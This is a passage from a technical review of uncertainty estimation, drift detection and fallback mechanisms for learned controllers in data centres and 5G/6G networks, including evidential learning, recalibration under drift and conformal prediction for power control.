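Any threshold between 3.4 and 15 would accept the two harmless new types and reject Amber. Ranking types by uncertainty is less reliable when the differences are small, since Opal has a higher uncertainty than Jade but a lower error. Gohil and colleagues suggest that designers set the threshold in gigabytes per second, according to the largest error they can tolerate. That requires calibrated uncertainty, so that an uncertainty of 1 corresponds to an error of about 1 gigabyte per second. The study does not show whether this holds, because it reports errors only as percentages.

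The second task used Sinan, a published model that reassigns processors every second. Its training data covered up to 150 users. Beyond that load, the share of requests that missed their performance target rose from 5% at 200 users to over 22% at 450. The researchers kept Sinan's model and calculated an interval around each prediction from the model's errors on 3,850 held-out examples, giving more weight to examples similar to the current input. If the interval was wider than 15% of the prediction, a simple scaling rule took over. This reduced missed targets by 2–11% at similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4–16% but would have required replacing Sinan's model.

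The interval's width comes from a weighted percentile of the held-out errors, so it can never exceed the largest of them, however unfamiliar the input is. This limit matters under distribution shift. The interval worked here because Sinan's errors near the edge of its training data were apparently large enough to exceed the threshold.

For storage, only the distance measure was fast enough. It took 7 microseconds per request, compared with 238 for a Bayesian network, while a typical storage request takes about 100. The system sent a request to both drives if the request was farther from the centre of the training data than 90% of the training examples were. Duplicating these requests, about 5% of the total, reduced average delay by 12% and the delay at the 99.9th percentile by 56%. But duplicating requests can reduce delays by itself, and the researchers did not compare their signal with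 duplicating a random 5%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the uncertainty signal.

Network controllers have similar time limits. A base station that schedules every half-millisecond has time for a distance calculation, but a neural network that takes 238 microseconds to run would use nearly half the slot. The fallback must also finish in time. Gohil and colleagues run Sinan's scaling rule in parallel with the model, so the rule's answer is ready when needed, and run a slow simulation only after rejecting a prediction.

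The accuracy of the signals is harder to transfer to a receiver, because the transmitted bits are rarely available to check predictions against. In a data centre, the operator soon sees how long a request took and can keep checking whether high uncertainty goes with large errors. Gohil and colleagues also propose retraining when most predictions in an interval are uncertain, but they did not test this trigger.

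### Later safeguards for streaming and congestion control

Learned streaming agents still generalise poorly to network conditions outside their training data, according to *SABR* (2025). Several later safeguards check an explicit condition instead of the agent's uncertainty. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), for example, an agent that is still learning has control only while the buffer is above a threshold, and a safe policy takes over below it. This prevented the very long freezes of early training without lowering the agent's final performance.

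*SafeSABR* (2026) checks each decision of a streaming agent on Starlink satellite connections, whose speed can drop abruptly. It predicts how much capacity is safe to use and tests whether the requested bitrate would drain the buffer too far. If the requested bitrate passes the test, the agent's choice stands. Otherwise, SafeSABR picks the highest bitrate below it that passes, or the lowest available if none does.

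Congestion control, which limits how many packets a sender may have in transit, offers an even simpler fallback. The learned controller Orca adjusts the limit W proposed by Cubic, a conventional algorithm, to

2^(2a) · W, with a between −1 and 1.

Orca can therefore cut Cubic's limit to a quarter or raise it fourfold, and setting a = 0 would hand control back to Cubic. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) show a case where handing back control would have helped. Cubic's limit was above 100 packets, to use spare capacity, but Orca kept reducing it to below 50. Instead of adding a hand-over, they changed the training to reward the controller for provably sensible behaviour, such as not lowering the limit when delays are short. The retrained controller provably met this requirement in 62–71% of time steps, and a run-time monitor could still be useful in the rest.

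Hè and colleagues protect Pensieve and two other learned controllers with explicit rules. They search for network conditions in which a controller does much worse than the best of several conventional methods, and compare its decisions with that method's. Their system uses these comparisons to learn rules that make the controller more cautious or more aggressive in particular states. The first round of rules closed 85% of the performance gap for Pensieve in the difficult conditions, and 80% for Sage, a congestion controller. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, while retraining often made it worse. The researchers compared their rules with retraining methods but not with an uncertainty-based hand-over.

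One of the reported failures would be hard to detect from the novelty of the inputs. Park, which assigns jobs to servers, sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle in 98% of decisions. A learned rule detects this failure from four conditions, including a small incoming job and a light load on a fast server. Each condition holds in at least a quarter of normal observations, so a monitor checking these measurements one at a time would find nothing unusual.

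## A drift index for agents that divide network capacity

*Uncertainty-aware zero-touch drift management for trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G networks* (Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, 2026) combines several signals into one number for monitoring agents that divide radio capacity between services. This Composite Drift Index adds up changes in the communication network's performance, the agent's behaviour and the agent's uncertainty. Evidential learning estimates the uncertainty using only one neural network and one pass through it.

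### Sharing resource blocks between slices

*Network slicing* runs several logically separate networks on the same equipment, each with its own service targets. The three standard types of slice are URLLC (ultra-reliable low-latency communication), for uses such as machine control; eMBB (enhanced mobile broadband), for phones and video; and mMTC (massive machine-type communication), for large numbers of simple sensors. The slices compete for resource blocks, the units of time and frequency in which a base station allocates capacity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an xApp that divides 100 blocks among the three.

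In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the agent receives the traffic load, the current allocation, the queues, the delays, the throughput and any missed service targets. It then chooses each slice's share, and its reward is

R = 0.6 · (targets met) + 0.3 · (throughput per block) − 0.1 · (excess delay).

The first term weights URLLC at 0.5, eMBB at 0.3 and mMTC at 0.2. An agent therefore loses 0.30 for missing the URLLC target and 0.12 for missing the mMTC target, so it should learn to protect URLLC first when it is short of blocks.

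### How an agent's performance decays

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) defines drift in reinforcement learning as a change in how actions lead to new states, or in the rewards. For example, if a factory connects hundreds of new machines, the URLLC queue grows faster than before under the same allocation. If a customer's new contract sets a stricter delay limit, the same delay earns less reward. Other software can also cause drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* points out that independently developed applications acting on the same resources make the network's behaviour change over time.

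Earlier studies measured the performance that these agents lose under drift. *On the Robustness of Controlled Deep Reinforcement Learning for Slice Placement* (Alves Esteves, Boubendir and colleagues, 2021) simulated unpredictable changes in load and found that a pure learning agent lost more performance than one guided by a conventional heuristic. *Learn to Slice, Slice to Learn* (2024) found that performance can stay low until the agent has adapted.

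A falling reward may mean that the agent is making bad choices, or that there is more traffic than any allocation could serve. Retraining would not help in the second case.

### Evidence as a network output

In evidential learning, a network outputs a strength of evidence αᵢ for each of K possible actions. The strengths define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. With S as the sum of the strengths, the probability of action i is αᵢ/S and the uncertainty is

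u = K / S.

With three actions, this gives:

| Strengths | Probabilities | Total S | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6 | 0.5 |
| (26, 2, 2) | 87%, 7%, 7% | 30 | 0.1 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 30 | 0.1 |

The first and third rows have the same probabilities but different uncertainty. The agent has little evidence about any action in the first row, and strong evidence that all three are equally good in the third. An ordinary softmax output cannot represent this difference.

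The strengths act like counts of past observations, but the network computes them from the current input, so they can be wrong like any other output. Ameur and colleagues set αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) + 1, where eᵢ is a non-negative network output. Each strength is therefore at least 2, which limits the uncertainty to at most 0.5. In the original version, αᵢ = eᵢ + 1, so the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence.

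The attraction of an evidential network is its speed. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) reports benchmarks in which an evidential network took about 1 millisecond and an ensemble of five networks took more than 3.

### Three terms in one index

The index at each time step is

D = (D_KPI + D_SA + I · D_U) / 3,

where I is a switch that is either 0 or 1.

D_KPI compares the latest KPIs k with their mean μ and covariance Σ from the end of training, using the Mahalanobis distance

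√((k − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (k − μ)).

For a single KPI, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several KPIs, it also accounts for how they usually vary together. Suppose throughput and delay both rise in busy hours, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above their means, the distance is 2.1. If delay is two above and throughput two below, the distance is 6.3, because this combination is rare. Ameur and colleagues rescale the distance to a range from 0 to 1.

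D_SA compares how often the agent now meets each state and takes each action (P) with the frequencies from the end of training (Q). It is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

With base-2 logarithms, this ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the agent used to favour URLLC in 50% of steps and now does so in 90%, D_SA is 0.38.

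D_U is the absolute difference between the average uncertainty over recently visited states and its reference level, again rescaled.

All three terms measure change in either direction. D_KPI grows when delays become unusually short or unusually long, and D_U grows when the agent becomes more or less certain. A quiet night with empty queues could therefore raise the index even though every slice meets its targets. The novelty monitors for channel estimators also reacted to benign shifts.

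The system raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps updating the reference data with current measurements. This prevents alarms about ordinary long-term change, but the system can miss a slow decline because the reference data shifts with it.

### When the uncertainty term counts

The index includes the uncertainty term only when the switch I is 1, which happens when D_KPI or D_SA exceeds its own threshold, or at every T-th time step. This works against the purpose Ameur and colleagues give for using uncertainty, which is to detect drift before performance falls.

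Suppose D_KPI and D_SA are still at 0.1, D_U has already risen to 0.9, and the alarm threshold is 0.3. At most steps, the index is (0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.07. It reaches (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.37 and sets off the alarm only at every T-th step. With T = 100, the early warning can come up to 99 steps late. The study does not give the value of T.

The researchers justify the switch by saying it saves computation, but counting the uncertainty at every step would add almost none. An evidential network outputs its evidence along with its decision, and the published algorithm already computes the uncertainty at every step.

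In the experiments, uncertainty rose immediately after the drift began. Ameur and colleagues do not report whether it rose before the KPIs changed, or by how many steps, so they have not shown that it gives early warning.

### Fallback first, then retraining

Ameur and colleagues describe a response to alarms but did not test it. A rule-based policy takes over while the agent retrains on a mix of older reference data and new data from the changed network, and then the agent returns to service. Keeping the older data should help the agent handle the earlier conditions if they return.

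Retraining from stored data suits only some agents. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action and can learn from old records. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) learn from actions that their current policy has just taken, so records from when the rule was in control are unsuitable. These agents would need to practise in a simulator of the new conditions or on the live network.

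*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) proposes the opposite order. Its system first recalibrates the input scaling, then fine-tunes the agent on recent data, then swaps in another trained agent, and uses a rule-based policy only if no substitute exists. With this order, a false alarm causes little disruption, but a badly failing agent stays in control for longer. For a URLLC slice, where a few seconds of bad allocations can breach the service contract, immediate fallback seems better.

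### What the experiments measured

Ameur and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and A2C agents on a simulated slicing task with one sudden, lasting change in conditions. The index was low for all three agents before the change and crossed the alarm threshold shortly after it. It rose fastest for A2C and slowest for DQN.

They then compared the index with three detectors adapted from other fields. The environment monitor forecasts the agent's actions and detects forecasting errors. The out-of-distribution detector predicts the next state and detects sudden prediction errors. The reward monitor detects falling rewards.

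| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Drift Index | 90.6% | 88.6% | 92.6% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 81.2% | 76.2% | 83.2% |
| Environment monitor | 72.2% | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| Reward monitor | 69.8% | 56.8% | 86.8% |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of drift cases the detector caught. The index made half as many errors as the best alternative.

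The paper's headline claim is a gain of "up to 23.4%" in detection accuracy, but it does not name the baseline, and the figure does not match any gain calculated from the published accuracies. Those gains are 9.4 percentage points (a relative gain of 11.6%) over the out-of-distribution detector, 18.4 points (25.5%) over the environment monitor, and 20.8 points (29.8%) over the reward monitor.

The scores are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test cases contained drift. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same cases, so this share should be the same for both, but it works out at 49% for the index and 38% for the reward monitor. Averaging over several agents or runs could explain part of the gap.

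A real network would have far fewer cases of drift than this. The scores imply that the index gave a false alarm in about 11% of the cases without drift. If only 1% of cases contained drift, more than 90% of alarms would be false, and each false alarm would replace a working agent with a simpler rule.

No experiment removes the uncertainty term, so the results do not show whether uncertainty improves detection. A section labelled an ablation study plots the three terms separately, and another section reports their correlations with the index as 0.81 for the state-action term, 0.72 for the KPI term and 0.69 for uncertainty. But any term correlates with a sum that contains it. Three unrelated signals of equal variance would each have a correlation of 0.58 with their average, even if one of them were pure noise. The researchers also favour evidential learning over ensembles for this task, but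 they did not test an ensemble.

### A formula for noise

The simulated allocations are continuous numbers, so the agents used a different form of evidential learning from the one with K/S. For each output, the network produces a prediction and three further numbers, ν, α and β. Amini and colleagues interpret ν and α as counts of imaginary observations, with ν supporting the predicted mean and α the predicted variance. They derive

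aleatoric uncertainty = β / (α − 1),

epistemic uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1)).

The first of these expressions is the expected variance of the noise, but Ameur and colleagues call it epistemic. They argue that a low α means the agent has seen few similar examples. The expression doesn't contain ν, the evidence for the prediction itself, so with α = 3 and β = 8 it equals 4 whatever the value of ν. With the same α and β, Amini's epistemic uncertainty falls from 4 when ν = 1 to 0.04 when ν = 100.

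The plotted uncertainties exceed 2, which is impossible for K/S, so they probably come from this expression. If so, the monitor may react to erratic traffic that the agent has already learned well, and retraining would not reduce that noise. The choice is not a convention of reinforcement learning either, since *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split as Amini and colleagues.

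### Doubts about evidential uncertainty

Even with the formula corrected, the result might not measure epistemic uncertainty, because several studies dispute that evidential networks measure it at all. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that different combinations of ν and β fit the data equally well, so training cannot determine their values. They trained 50 networks on data whose noise had a standard deviation of 3. The aleatoric formula gave about 0.7 at most, so it did not measure the noise correctly either. The epistemic estimate mainly reflected how quickly the network had learned each part of the curve, and they concluded that only relative changes in the estimate are meaningful.

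For networks that choose between classes or actions, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what common training objectives aim for. On familiar inputs, the ideal total evidence is

S = K + 1/λ,

where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. For three actions, λ = 0.1 gives an uncertainty of 3/13 = 0.23, and λ = 0.01 gives 3/103 = 0.03. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. In their tests, the uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although accuracy improved. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks work as out-of-distribution detectors. They propose training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. This worked better but made training more expensive.

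Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested whether evidential networks' uncertainty matches how much a network's predictions vary with its training data. They measured this variation by retraining an ordinary network on 100 resampled data sets. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from it, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues add that tasks such as out-of-distribution detection need only relative uncertainty, which may explain why evidential networks do well at them.

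Defenders mostly accept the criticism and claim less for the method. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) agree that K/S does not vanish with unlimited data, but argue that it measures "distributional" uncertainty, meaning how widely the class probabilities could vary for a given input. On corrupted images, K/S followed other measures of distributional uncertainty, while ensemble disagreement showed a different trend. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of search results, keeps evidential learning as a useful heuristic. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that the method is unsuitable for proper epistemic uncertainty.

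Akgül and colleagues offer a practical argument for using an evidential value network. They added one to PPO and tested the agent on simulated walking robots whose joints lost and regained strength. Its average final score was 25% higher than ordinary PPO's, and 33% higher when the agent also used the uncertainty to guide exploration. Computing time rose by only about 1%. They had to add further constraints to keep training stable, and did not check whether the uncertainty was calibrated.

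The Composite Drift Index needs only changes from a reference level, so it could work with an uncertainty signal whose absolute value has no meaning. The signal is less suitable for deciding when a retrained agent is ready. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that evidential networks can stop learning from inputs for which they have no evidence, and these are likely to be the inputs that drift has introduced. If λ sets the uncertainty on familiar inputs, that uncertainty could also return to normal as readily after retraining on a small sample as on a large one. An operator would therefore have to judge the agent by its KPIs in a trial before giving it back control.

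## Throughput predictors whose inputs are shifted on purpose

One way to test whether uncertainty stays reliable under drift is to change a model's inputs by known amounts and measure its calibration after each change. Walchatwar, Hata and Kattepur (2026), in *Explainability of Predictive Uncertainty Models Under Drift in the Telecom Domain*, did this at Ericsson with a Monte Carlo dropout model and an ensemble of five neural networks, both trained on measurements from a real cellular network. The dropout model's calibration got steadily worse as drift increased, while the ensemble's hardly changed.

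The researchers presented the study at *Catch, Adapt, and Operate*, a workshop on monitoring models under drift at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In its *Call for papers*, the workshop also invited exploratory and unfinished research.

### A robot on a private 4G network

The measurements come from iV2I+, a public data set described in *Towards an AI-enabled Connected Industry* (Hernangómez, Palaios and colleagues, 2023). A driverless floor sweeper carrying a modem drove around an industrial site in Berlin for three days and collected 16 hours of data over a private 4G network with one base station. The route included an outdoor area, places without a line of sight to the base station and places without coverage. Each row of the data set covers one second and contains the throughput, radio measurements and the sweeper's distance from the base station.

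Walchatwar and colleagues altered four of these radio measurements:

- RSRP, the average power of the base station's reference signals
- RSSI, the total power received across the band, including noise and interference
- RSRQ, a measure of signal quality calculated from the other two
- SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio

They injected drift at levels from 5% to 50%, but their slides do not define the percentage. It could be the size of the change or the share of samples changed.

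Both models use the same small network, with ten inputs, about 12,000 weights and one output, presumably the throughput. The dropout rate is 20%. The uncertainty is the variance of the predictions, across passes for the dropout model and across members for the ensemble. This variance measures only how much the predictions disagree, but the prediction errors also include noise, so both models are probably overconfident.

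### Calibration error for numerical predictions

The expected calibration error compares confidence with the share of right answers, but a throughput prediction is almost never exactly right. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, therefore proposed the *expected normalised calibration error* (ENCE). One sorts the predictions by their predicted standard deviation and divides them into N bins of equal size. For each bin j, one computes the typical predicted spread s_j (the root of the mean predicted variance) and the typical actual error e_j (the root of the mean squared error). Then

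ENCE = (1/N) Σ |s_j − e_j| / s_j.

If the predicted spread in a bin is 2 Mbit/s and the actual error is 3 Mbit/s, the bin contributes |2 − 3| / 2 = 0.5 to the ENCE. With a spread of 3 and an error of 2, it contributes 0.33. An underconfident bin contributes at most 1, but an overconfident bin's contribution has no upper limit. An ENCE above 1 means that the errors in at least one bin are more than twice as large as predicted.

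The score does not show whether the predicted spread is too wide or too narrow. A spread of 2 gives 0.2 whether the error is 1.6 or 2.4, so the error can grow by half without changing the score. Levi and colleagues point out that a model that gives every prediction the same spread scores zero if that spread matches its overall error, a gap the ECE shares. They recommend also reporting how much the predicted spreads vary, but the Ericsson slides do not include this.

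ENCE is still a reasonable choice. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration measures on 26 data sets and found ENCE to be one of the two most dependable. It also found that the measures often give conflicting results for the same model, so researchers could pick one that makes their method look good.

### Recalibration by isotonic regression

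Walchatwar and colleagues recalibrated both models with *isotonic regression*, which fits the never-decreasing curve closest to the data. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) recommended this method for recalibrating the probabilities of numerical predictions. The Ericsson study uses it to match predicted variances to squared errors.

Suppose four held-out predictions have these variances and errors:

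| Predicted variance | Squared error | Recalibrated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |

The two middle errors are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average. A new prediction with a variance of 3 then gets a recalibrated variance of 5.

Isotonic regression fits a step function, so many predictions end up with the same uncertainty. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (Pernot, 2023) reports only 138 different uncertainties among 13,885 recalibrated predictions of molecular energies.

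Isotonic regression also caps the recalibrated variance. In the example, the held-out data contain no raw variance above 4, so a new prediction with a variance of 40 would usually get 9 as well. Levi and colleagues preferred to multiply all spreads by one constant, partly because isotonic regression imposes a minimum as well as this maximum. The maximum is a problem for a monitor because drift could raise the raw variance tenfold while the recalibrated variance stays at the cap. It would be safer to base alarms on the raw variance and use the recalibrated variance only to judge the likely size of an error.

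Isotonic regression does not protect against drift either. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) notes that it guarantees calibration only on the sample used to fit it.

### Results from no drift to 50%

The table shows the ENCE of both models before and after recalibration:

| Model | No drift | 10% drift | 25% drift | 50% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.847 | 0.912 | 1.034 | 1.256 |
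| Dropout, recalibrated | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.171 | 0.203 |
| Ensemble | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| Ensemble, recalibrated | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.067 |

The dropout model's calibration error rose by 48% between no drift and 50% drift. Values this high suggest that the model was overconfident in every bin. If so, its prediction errors averaged 1.85 times the predicted spread without drift and 2.26 times at 50% drift. Recalibration removed about 83% of the calibration error at every drift level, but the remainder still rose by 43%. At 50% drift, the recalibrated dropout model was only about as well calibrated as the ensemble without recalibration.

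Recalibration helped both models at every level. Calibration clearly degraded only for the dropout model, and the recalibrated ensemble's score even fell slightly. Walchatwar and colleagues' summary, "Calibration always helps — but degrades under drift", therefore fully fits only the dropout model.

The 0.007 fall in the ensemble's score is probably chance. When Pernot shuffled the order of his predictions, which changes how predictions with equal uncertainty fall into bins, the ENCE of 0.064 varied with a standard deviation of 0.004. Small scores also depend on bin size. With 65 predictions per bin and normally distributed errors, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.07. The slides do not include the number of bins or test predictions.

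They also leave open whether the researchers fitted the recalibration once, on unaltered data, or again at each drift level. Refitting requires the true throughput under the new conditions. If the researchers refitted, the recalibrated ensemble's stable score would show little about a deployed model that was last recalibrated before the drift.

The raw scores do not depend on the answer. The ensemble's raw score was also stable, but surprisingly low. For it to be that low, the five members' disagreement would have to be about as large as their total error, including noise, which is unusual for networks trained on the same data.

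### Stable calibration and the need for an alarm

A monitor needs uncertainty that rises when errors rise, and a stable ENCE does not show that this happened. ENCE stays the same whether an ensemble's errors and predicted spreads both double or neither changes, but only the first case should trigger an alarm. *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024) likewise treats calibration on familiar inputs and detection of unfamiliar ones as separate requirements.

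The slides don't give the error or the variance at each drift level. The abstract of *Explainability of predictive uncertainty models under drift in the telecom domain* reports only that the dropout model's uncertainty rose markedly, while the ensemble's estimates were "more stable but less adaptive".

Together with the scores, this suggests that the dropout model's predicted spread grew with the drift, but its errors grew faster. For example, if the spread rose by 40%, an increase in the ratio from 1.85 to 2.26 would mean that the errors rose by about 71%. A monitor could use the spread to raise an alarm, but not to estimate how bad the predictions had become.

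If the ensemble's spread barely changed and its calibration held, its errors barely changed either. The drift was then harmless to the ensemble, a monitor should not have raised an alarm, and "less adaptive" would be unfair criticism. But the raw score of about 0.2 would also fit an ensemble that went from 20% underconfident to 20% overconfident, with errors growing by 50% while its spread barely changed. The recalibrated scores leave less room for such a change, but only if the researchers did not refit the recalibration. Publishing the error at each drift level would show which explanation is correct.

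As with traffic forecasts, the true throughput is known soon after the prediction, so an operator can base retraining decisions on recent errors. Uncertainty is more useful for decisions that must be made before the true throughput is known, such as slowing a remotely controlled robot before it enters an area where the connection might fail.

### Tracing uncertainty to its inputs

Walchatwar and colleagues also tested whether *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output, can explain a rise in uncertainty. They applied two standard methods, usually used to explain predictions, to the predicted variance. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between one output and the average output among the inputs. LIME varies the inputs slightly around one example and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs.

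Suppose the variance rises from 4 to 9 and SHAP attributes 4 of the additional 5 to the SNR. An engineer would then check the SNR measurement first. The researchers altered only four of the ten inputs, so they knew which ones SHAP should identify. They report that the attributions consistently tracked the deterioration in uncertainty, and recommend them as a diagnostic tool. The slides contain no attribution values, so it is unclear how reliably the method identified the altered inputs.

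Attribution would add little to an ensemble whose variance barely changes, because there would be little rise to explain. It is also less precise when inputs depend on each other. For example, RSRQ is calculated from RSRP and RSSI, so an attribution method may divide a rise in variance among the three fairly arbitrarily.

Explanations can also deteriorate. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) measured how faithfully explanations matched models' decisions over four successive periods. The match was worse in the last period than in the first for every model, including the retrained ones. Using an old explanation for a newer model worsened the match by a fixed amount, regardless of how much drift had accumulated. These results concern explanations of decisions, and nobody has shown that explanations of uncertainty behave the same way.

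### Evidence from other benchmarks

The Ericsson results partly agree with an influential benchmark from Google. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested uncertainty methods on images, text and online advertising data. They distorted two sets of photographs in 16 ways, such as by blurring them, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling, the standard way to recalibrate a classifier, worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Ensembles were the best calibrated under strong distortion. Wider single networks did not match them, so the advantage was not just due to having more weights. Five networks achieved most of the gain, though ensembles of up to 50 gave further improvements.

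Performance on familiar data did not reliably predict performance under shift. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian network trained by variational inference was the least accurate on normal images, but gave the best probabilities once the researchers rotated or moved the digits far enough. Most methods also made confident predictions about images that did not show digits.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Gustafsson and others, which also found that ensembles usually do better than dropout on unfamiliar data. The 2026 paper itself examines a kind of ensemble whose members share most of their weights, which could suit a base station that lacks the memory for five full networks.

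The direction of the miscalibration varies between applications. *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026) forecasts how much computing power vehicles could lend to a network, using data for 45 base stations. Its 95% prediction intervals contained the true value 99.0% of the time with dropout and 98.1% with an ensemble, so both methods were too cautious. The dropout model in the Ericsson study, however, was apparently far too confident. An operator therefore has to check each model on held-out data from its own network.

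Researchers have also tried training models to handle shifts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains a Bayesian model to work on many small random samples of the training data. Because the samples are small, their mix of inputs differs by chance from that of the full set. The method was more accurate and better calibrated than existing methods under covariate shift. However, resampling only changes how often existing examples appear, so it cannot produce a kind of interference that nobody has recorded.

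### Artificial and real drift

Altering the inputs lets researchers control the cause and size of a shift. They can increase the shift in steps and compare two models under the same change, which is rarely possible in a working network.

Altering a recorded measurement differs from changing the radio conditions. When the robot drives away from the base station, both SNR and throughput fall, and a model that has learned this relation may still predict correctly. If a researcher lowers only the recorded SNR, the throughput in the data stays high and the model's lower prediction is wrong. Walchatwar and colleagues call their drift a covariate shift, but changing the inputs alone also changes their relation to throughput. This drift resembles the effect of a faulty modem, where the solution is to repair the modem rather than retrain the model.

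The alterations may also create impossible combinations. On a 4G channel of this width, the three power measurements follow the formula

RSRQ = 20 + RSRP − RSSI,

in decibels. An RSRP of −90 and an RSSI of −60 give an RSRQ of −10. If 10% drift meant scaling each value by 10%, the three would become −99, −66 and −11, but the formula requires −13. A model might react more strongly to such a contradiction than to real drift. The percentages would also be hard to interpret, because a change in RSRP from −90 to −99 is an eightfold drop in power.

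Some changes that affect throughput do not affect the four radio measurements. Hernangómez and colleagues sent data to the robot at a target rate of either 80 or 20 Mbit/s. When the signal is strong, switching to the lower rate cuts throughput to a quarter without changing the signal. The model's uncertainty cannot change in response unless its inputs include the amount of data sent.

The same data set would allow a more realistic test, such as training on the indoor part of the route and testing on the outdoor part. The project that produced it has already made a similar comparison with cars. Hernangómez (2025) presented throughput predictions for highway drives from a model trained on suburban drives, alongside predictions from an adaptive model designed to detect and react to drift. Outside networking, *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data* (Friesacher, Svensson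 and Winiwarter, 2025) studied uncertainty estimates under drift that built up over time in a company's own measurements. Splitting data by place or time gives less control over the shift but keeps the natural links between the inputs and the true answer.

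## Power control with conformal error bars

Unlike isotonic regression, *conformal prediction* gives a guarantee for new data. It turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. This holds however accurate the model is, provided the new data resemble the calibration data in a precise sense.

Simeone and colleagues illustrate the method with an unlicensed device that shares a frequency band with a licensed user. The device may transmit only if the interference it causes at the licensed receiver stays within a limit.

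### From one guess to a set of possible gains

The interference equals the device's transmit power multiplied by the gain of the channel from the device to the licensed receiver. The device doesn't know this gain, so it uses a model to predict it. The usual approach treats the prediction as exact. If the limit is 1 and the predicted gain is 0.5, the device transmits at a power of 2. If the true gain is 0.8, the interference is 1.6, which is over the limit.

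With a prediction set, the device sets its power for the largest gain in the set. If the set runs from 0.3 to 0.8, the device transmits at 1/0.8 = 1.25, which stays within the limit for every gain in that range. If the set extends to a gain of 1.25, the power falls to 1/1.25 = 0.8. More uncertainty about the channel therefore means less power and a lower data rate.

Simeone and colleagues limit the average interference, including cases where the true gain lies outside the set. Suppose this happens in at most 10% of cases and the interference can never exceed 5. If the device keeps the interference at or below 0.5 for every gain in the set, the average is at most 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

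### Calibrating with 99 past errors

To build sets that miss the true gain at most 10% of the time, conformal prediction proceeds as follows:

1. Collect N = 99 examples that the model was not trained on, each with a predicted and a true gain.
2. Give each example a score that is higher the worse the prediction fits. Here the score is the size of the error in decibels.
3. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold, where α is the tolerated error rate. With α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score.
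4. For each new prediction, include every gain whose score would not exceed the threshold.

If the 90th smallest error is 3 decibels, the set extends 3 decibels on either side of the prediction, and the device has to halve its power. If the error is 6 decibels, the device has to cut its power to a quarter.

If the new example comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. The set based on the 90th old score contains the true gain if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

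A set's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true answer, and this is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α. The argument uses only ranks, so the guarantee holds even for a misspecified Bayesian model, though an inaccurate model produces larger sets. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues note that a set built from the model's probabilities, by adding answers until their probabilities total 90%, is usually too small because models tend to be overconfident.

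The guarantee is an average over many calibration sets and many users. Across calibration sets of 99 examples, the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Stricter targets need more data. For 99.99% coverage, an operator needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, because with fewer the formula requires a score beyond the largest one available, and the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

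When data are scarce, such as when only a few pilots are available, Cohen and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which trains several models, each on a different part of the data, and scores every example with a model that was not trained on it. No data need to be set aside, but the guaranteed coverage drops to about 1 − 2α, or 80% when the target error rate α is 10%, and training takes several times as much computation.

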